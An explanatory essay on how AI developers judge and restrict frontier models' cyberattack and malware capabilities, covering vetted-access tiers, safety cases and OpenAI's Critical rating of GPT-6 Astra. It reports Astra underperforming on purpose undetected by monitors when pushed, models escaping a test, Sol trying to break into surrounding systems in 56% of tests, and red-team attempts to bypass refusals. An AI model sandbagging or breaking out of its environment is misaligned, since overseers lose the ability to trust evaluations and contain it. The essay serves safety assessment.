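The program checks much of what a filter can't detect. Applicants prove their identity and describe their work, and a red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old and have two certified testers. Independent researchers can't get beyond Defense Access, however skilled they are. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

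In practice, the filters may not match the categories. Anthropic calls reverse engineering benign, but an October version of the program's page warned that the filters might interrupt malware analysis for ordinary users and advised those affected to apply to the program. Even approved users may have some permitted work blocked.

It is less clear whether an approved red team may have Claude write malware. An earlier version of the rules blocked ransomware code even for verified users. The current list of uses banned in every tier includes extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, but not malware development. Anthropic's usage policy bans creating malware but exempts security tools that people develop for systems they own or have permission to test. A red team could reasonably read this as permission to build a controlled imitation of malware, but the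 filter might still block the request.

An attacker might steal an approved account, or an employee might misuse one. Anthropic therefore requires stronger login security in the higher tiers and normally keeps users' data so it can look for misuse.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026), OpenAI also divided vetted defenders into two tiers by the work they do. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen cyber requests, for jobs such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to be better at some specialised tasks and to refuse less.

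OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, including some for exploit chains and ways of gaining wider permissions:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters raised the rate by only half a percentage point, so the model's own training is enough to make it refuse nearly all of these requests. Blue may still be useful, because the test concentrates on offensive work and a malware analyst's questions might get very different results.

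The test measures willingness rather than ability. Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench under the standard step limit, but worse on ExploitGym. OpenAI rated both High for cyber capability, below Critical, even though one completed almost 50 times as many of the advanced requests as the other.

The restrictions hurt defenders who need offensive help and don't have Red access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Inside the Red tier, the concern is misuse, because a model that completes 95% of such requests will do little to stop an intruder who has taken over an approved account. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal promises, and since September it has required individual users to have hardware security keys. It also lets companies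 such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build the models into products for their own customers, which extends the benefit to more users but puts more people between OpenAI and the final user. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model.

OpenAI bans malware creation even for trusted users. The ban makes sense even though Red users can get help with exploits, the harder part of a destructive worm. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, malware help matters most to people who already have an exploit, and a Red account could provide one. The ban makes red teams' work somewhat less realistic, because they have to write their imitation malware themselves or get it elsewhere. Attackers can do the same, and a user could also ask for components that look like ordinary software.

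### Removing attack material from training

Account checks don't work once people can download a model and run it on their own computers. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to help with cyberattacks by removing cyberattack material from its training data. Moonshot released the model in October 2026 and made it available for download in November.

Removing this material may leave much of the ability in place. Anthropic thinks Opus 5's cyber skills probably came from general improvement, and a developer can't remove general programming and reasoning skill without making the model worse at other tasks.

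Defenders lose the same knowledge as attackers, and Moonshot can't restore it for a hospital's security team by approving an account. The team could train the model further on attack material, but so could a criminal group with enough money and expertise, and neither would need Moonshot's permission. The measure probably most hinders people who can't retrain a model, including many of the novices that company thresholds focus on. How much it hinders them in building malware is unknown, and a model that is still excellent at programming may have lost very little of its ability to help them.

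## Deciding whether a threshold has been reached

A single score is almost never enough to determine whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to decide using several evaluations and other evidence, and to consider how different users might combine the model's abilities. Help with complex malware should therefore count for more in a model that can also move from one machine to another.

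Several sources of evidence are better than one only if they measure different things. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is over a threshold, and then sees three positive results, each three times as likely if the model is over the threshold as if it is not. The probability rises to 87% if the tests are independent, but only to 43% if the second and third tests just repeat the first. Cyber assessments can easily rely on overlapping tests, because exploit benchmarks are plentiful and tests of malware development are rare.

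### A safety case for malware development

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to cyberattacks. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which is too broad to test, and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. It also lists the assumptions behind each step and the ways the argument could fail, called defeaters.

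The narrower claims come from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest risk models first, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They list malware development as a possible method, but their worked example covers finding and exploiting flaws.

The main claim of a short safety case on malware could be that the model does not create unacceptable risk by helping programmers with no security training build ransomware that could shut down a hospital. Five smaller claims would have to be true to support it.

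| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| These programmers are the right group to test | A risk model that outside experts have reviewed | Criminal groups gain more from the model than novices do |
| A harmless program with similar engineering demands is a good substitute for ransomware | Expert judgement, and results from people whose skill is known | The substitute doesn't have to avoid detection |
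| The pass mark separates novices from skilled developers | Scores of both groups without AI | Paid volunteers don't try as hard as criminals |
| Novices using the model, and the model alone, stay below the pass mark | A controlled trial and automated tests, with safeguards off | The trial is too small to rule out a large gain |
| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Good tools, large budgets, extra training on similar tasks | Attackers later find better tools, or the model underperforms on purpose |

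If an assessor is 90% confident in each of the template's five claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in future. Without probabilities, every claim can look sound even when the case as a whole is too weak to support a release.

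The last claim has become harder to defend. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the leading models were very unlikely to be able to underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to underperform, could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted, but it makes a low score from such a model less reassuring.

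The best current models would probably fail at the fourth claim anyway, given what one developer achieved with VoidLink. A company that can't argue that its model lacks an ability has to argue that its safeguards keep attackers from using that ability. OpenAI had to switch to this second argument in the summer of 2026, because of exploits rather than malware.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

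On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached Critical, the top cyber level in its framework. Astra could have reached that level either by developing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company came to this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

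OpenAI acted before it had a firmer answer. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and monitored everything the model did as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime. Some of the delays had a different cause, since OpenAI had already paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

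The tests that OpenAI had used for the level below, High, were no longer of any use. OpenAI retired two of them, an internal set of capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench, because they were saturated. It also dropped a third evaluation, VulnLMP, in favour of newer benchmarks and expert assessments. Six benchmarks took their place:

| Benchmark | Task | What affects its value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
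| ExploitBench | Write exploits for 41 published flaws in a browser engine | Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting |
| ExploitBench, internal version | The same for 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | Astra's training data ended before anyone published them |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working exploits | Only exploits of the intended flaw count |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in browser engines | OpenAI had to improve the public version's grading |
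| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 programs do without their source code | Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, so the test is nearly saturated |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software similar to some in OpenAI's own systems | Astra broke 10 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one |

OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and used that instead. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on the internal version, which uses newer flaws. The drop from 100% is consistent with contamination, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the two scores may measure success differently.

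Astra also found and used two zero-days while working on the internal version. A model can't have memorized an unpublished flaw, so these discoveries are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

### Experts and outside testers

The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's security experts told Astra to break into two hardened, widely used targets: a browser and the core of an operating system. They could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra ran as a team of up to 64 agents.

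Astra took 29 hours to break the browser, but the experts then realised that this build lacked some of the public release's protections. They told Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, got less dramatic results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the main test is FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, but solved none of the seven hardest challenges and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. (Both models did better on the challenges labelled Hard than on those labelled Medium, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were only partly right.)

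These results leave room to dispute OpenAI's conclusion. The first route to Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI has described only two such successes, and Irregular saw none. A strict assessor could have decided that Astra was close to the threshold but had not been shown to cross it.

OpenAI's interpretation is still the better one, because a model's success under generous conditions is better evidence of what it can do than its failure under stricter ones. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and days to work, as a determined attacker would.

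### No test of malware development

None of the capability tests in the system card measured how well Astra builds malware. SRE-Bench comes closest in subject because some of its programs involve cleaning up malware, but that is a defender's task and requires understanding code rather than writing it. Irregular's separate set of 22 short challenges includes some on evading defences, which malware often has to do. The rest concern finding flaws, exploiting them or attacking networks.

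OpenAI could have run such tests. The Forum lists malicious code generation as an established type of evaluation, in which a model writes code for a particular harmful behaviour, such as encrypting files. But those tasks are much smaller than complex malware, and Astra would probably have scored near the maximum on them too.

OpenAI reached its most serious cyber finding so far without any direct evidence on malware help, one of the Forum's five strong indicators. This was reasonable, because the Critical threshold doesn't mention malware and the evidence on exploits was strong. The finding also shows that malware help is not a necessary sign of dangerous capability. But the same tests could miss a model that is better at malware than at exploits.

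The gap also affects how to read the card's threat scenarios, one of which is an exploit that could spread by itself through a widely used system. OpenAI's tests provide evidence about whether Astra could write the exploit, but much less about whether it could build the rest of the worm.

### The UK institute's cyber range

Three months after the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an outside check that is relevant to the second route to Critical, attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. Its cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review, and nobody had planted a way in. By contrast, the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, in April, faced a small, weakly defended network.

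GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

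Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, since all the runs attacked the same one.

The attack was easier than a real one would be because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Disabling the safeguards was right for a test of ability. But because of the error, the success rate doesn't show how often the models would have got in without the head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, though, the error can't explain why the two newer models succeeded every time and Sol never did.

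The range's lack of defenders is its most important limitation for predicting harm, particularly as Irregular's results suggest that avoiding notice is one of Astra's weaker skills. The range shows that Astra can find its own way through a well-designed network, which supports OpenAI's rating. It can't show how often Astra would succeed against a company with alert staff, or how well Astra builds malware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

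### Deciding too early or too late

A company that restricts a model too early hinders defenders and may delay a useful product. If the company restricts it too late, it may give attackers an ability that it can't take back, especially if the model's weights are stolen or published.

The comparison can be made explicit. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is over the threshold, $H$ the extra harm it would then do each year without restrictions, $f$ the share of that harm the restrictions would prevent, and $C$ their yearly cost, including attacks that succeed because defenders had worse tools. Restrictions are worthwhile when

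$$p f H > C$$

Suppose $H$ is $4 billion, which is within the range that Halstead and Righetti estimated for an unrestricted model that helps hackers write exploits. If restrictions prevent half of the harm and cost $200 million, they are worthwhile when $p$ is above 10%. If attackers can get similar help from another model, so that restrictions prevent only a tenth of the harm, $p$ has to be above 50%. The right decision therefore depends on what other developers have released. These figures are invented, apart from the range for $H$.

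Models that anyone can download are catching up fairly quickly. In 2025 AISI found them 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability, and it later measured a smaller gap. It cautions that these gaps don't predict how soon downloadable models will match the large improvements of spring 2026. Restrictions on a model like Astra may therefore give defenders only some months to find and fix flaws, so it matters a great deal whether defenders can use the model during that time.

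### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's announcement in August effectively set a rule that a model is treated as above a threshold unless testers can show it is below. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule for biological and chemical weapons but not for cyber.

The main argument for the rule is that tests tend to miss some of what a model can do. Testers have limited time and tools, while attackers can keep trying for years after a release. The developer also knows more about the model than outsiders do and makes money by releasing it, so the developer should have to produce the evidence. And a company can loosen restrictions later if they prove unnecessary.

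Applying the rule in August also had little downside for defenders, because Astra wasn't yet on sale. OpenAI began adding protections more than three weeks before it was sure. If it had waited until 1 September, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker security, shortly after other OpenAI models had escaped from a test.

Its drawbacks grow once the model is on the market. In *The safety penalty*, a Cisco Talos post, Bianco (2026) makes an argument similar to Campbell and colleagues' about security teams responding to an attack in real time. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run.

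The system card measures some of that friction. Defenders often write a trial exploit to check whether a flaw is dangerous enough to fix first. Astra completed only 2.4% of such requests with ordinary access, but 92% with Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders. For authorised attacks that test an organisation's security, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The burden therefore falls mostly on defenders who haven't been vetted, including those who discover during an incident that they need to be.

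A deeper objection is that the rule may stop distinguishing between models. Proving that a very capable model *can't* do something is nearly impossible, especially when the tests are saturated, so before long companies won't be able to provide that proof for any leading model. In terms of the formula, demanding such proof means restricting a model even when $p$ is very small, which is justified only if the harm is enormous or the restrictions have few drawbacks.

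The objection is much stronger against blanket restrictions than against restrictions with exceptions. A reasonable policy would give vetted defenders early access and put the burden of proof on the developer for general release, where the developer can't check who the users are. It should also set a review date, since restrictions become less useful as other models catch up. Small organisations would still be at a disadvantage, and fast vetting would help them more than a looser threshold.

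### Judging the safeguards

Once OpenAI had found that Astra was Critical, the decision to release it depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. The company had to guard against both attackers misusing the model and the model attacking systems without being told to.

OpenAI guarded against misuse with refusals, automated monitors and reviews of suspicious accounts. In a test of prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This test left out the monitors, so the full system should block more. Four outside companies tried to bypass the full set of safeguards without weakening the model's hacking ability, and none succeeded. OpenAI's own searches found some new ways to get the model to help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

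To test for the second danger, OpenAI gave models extremely hard exploit tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. With production safeguards off, Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests and Astra during none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident, so it covers a situation the company already knew about. The result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations the company hasn't thought of.

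OpenAI's leadership judged these safeguards sufficient on the recommendation of an internal safety group. The public has seen only a summary of the report the leadership relied on, because the full version could help attackers. Keeping the details secret is justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking the most important judgement in the process. The Forum, which includes OpenAI, says that deciding how much cyber risk is acceptable requires input from security experts, policymakers and others outside the companies.

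### Malware help after zero-days

A malware test would barely help an assessor decide whether a model like Astra has crossed a threshold. If exploit tests have already made the assessor 95% sure that it has, a positive malware result would raise that only to 98%, assuming such a result is three times as likely above the threshold as below it. If the assessor were only 30% sure about a model, the same result would raise that to 56%, which could easily change the decision.

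The test would be more useful for less capable models, including some from the same family. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, as High and protects it with safeguards designed for the previous generation. If GPT-6 Sol proved able to build complex malware as well as Astra does, OpenAI would have good reason to strengthen those safeguards.

Help with malware also matters for estimating harm after a model has crossed the threshold, because Halstead and Righetti estimate that most hobbyists and individual professional hackers who have a suitable exploit still couldn't build the rest of a destructive worm.

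Irregular's results are another reason not to infer one of these skills from a different one. On its short challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% at finding and exploiting flaws and 51% at evading defences, while Astra averaged 100% and 52%. The set is small, and evasion is only one part of malware development. But an assessor who had estimated Astra's evasion skill from its exploit scores would have been badly wrong, and might make the same mistake about its ability to build malware.
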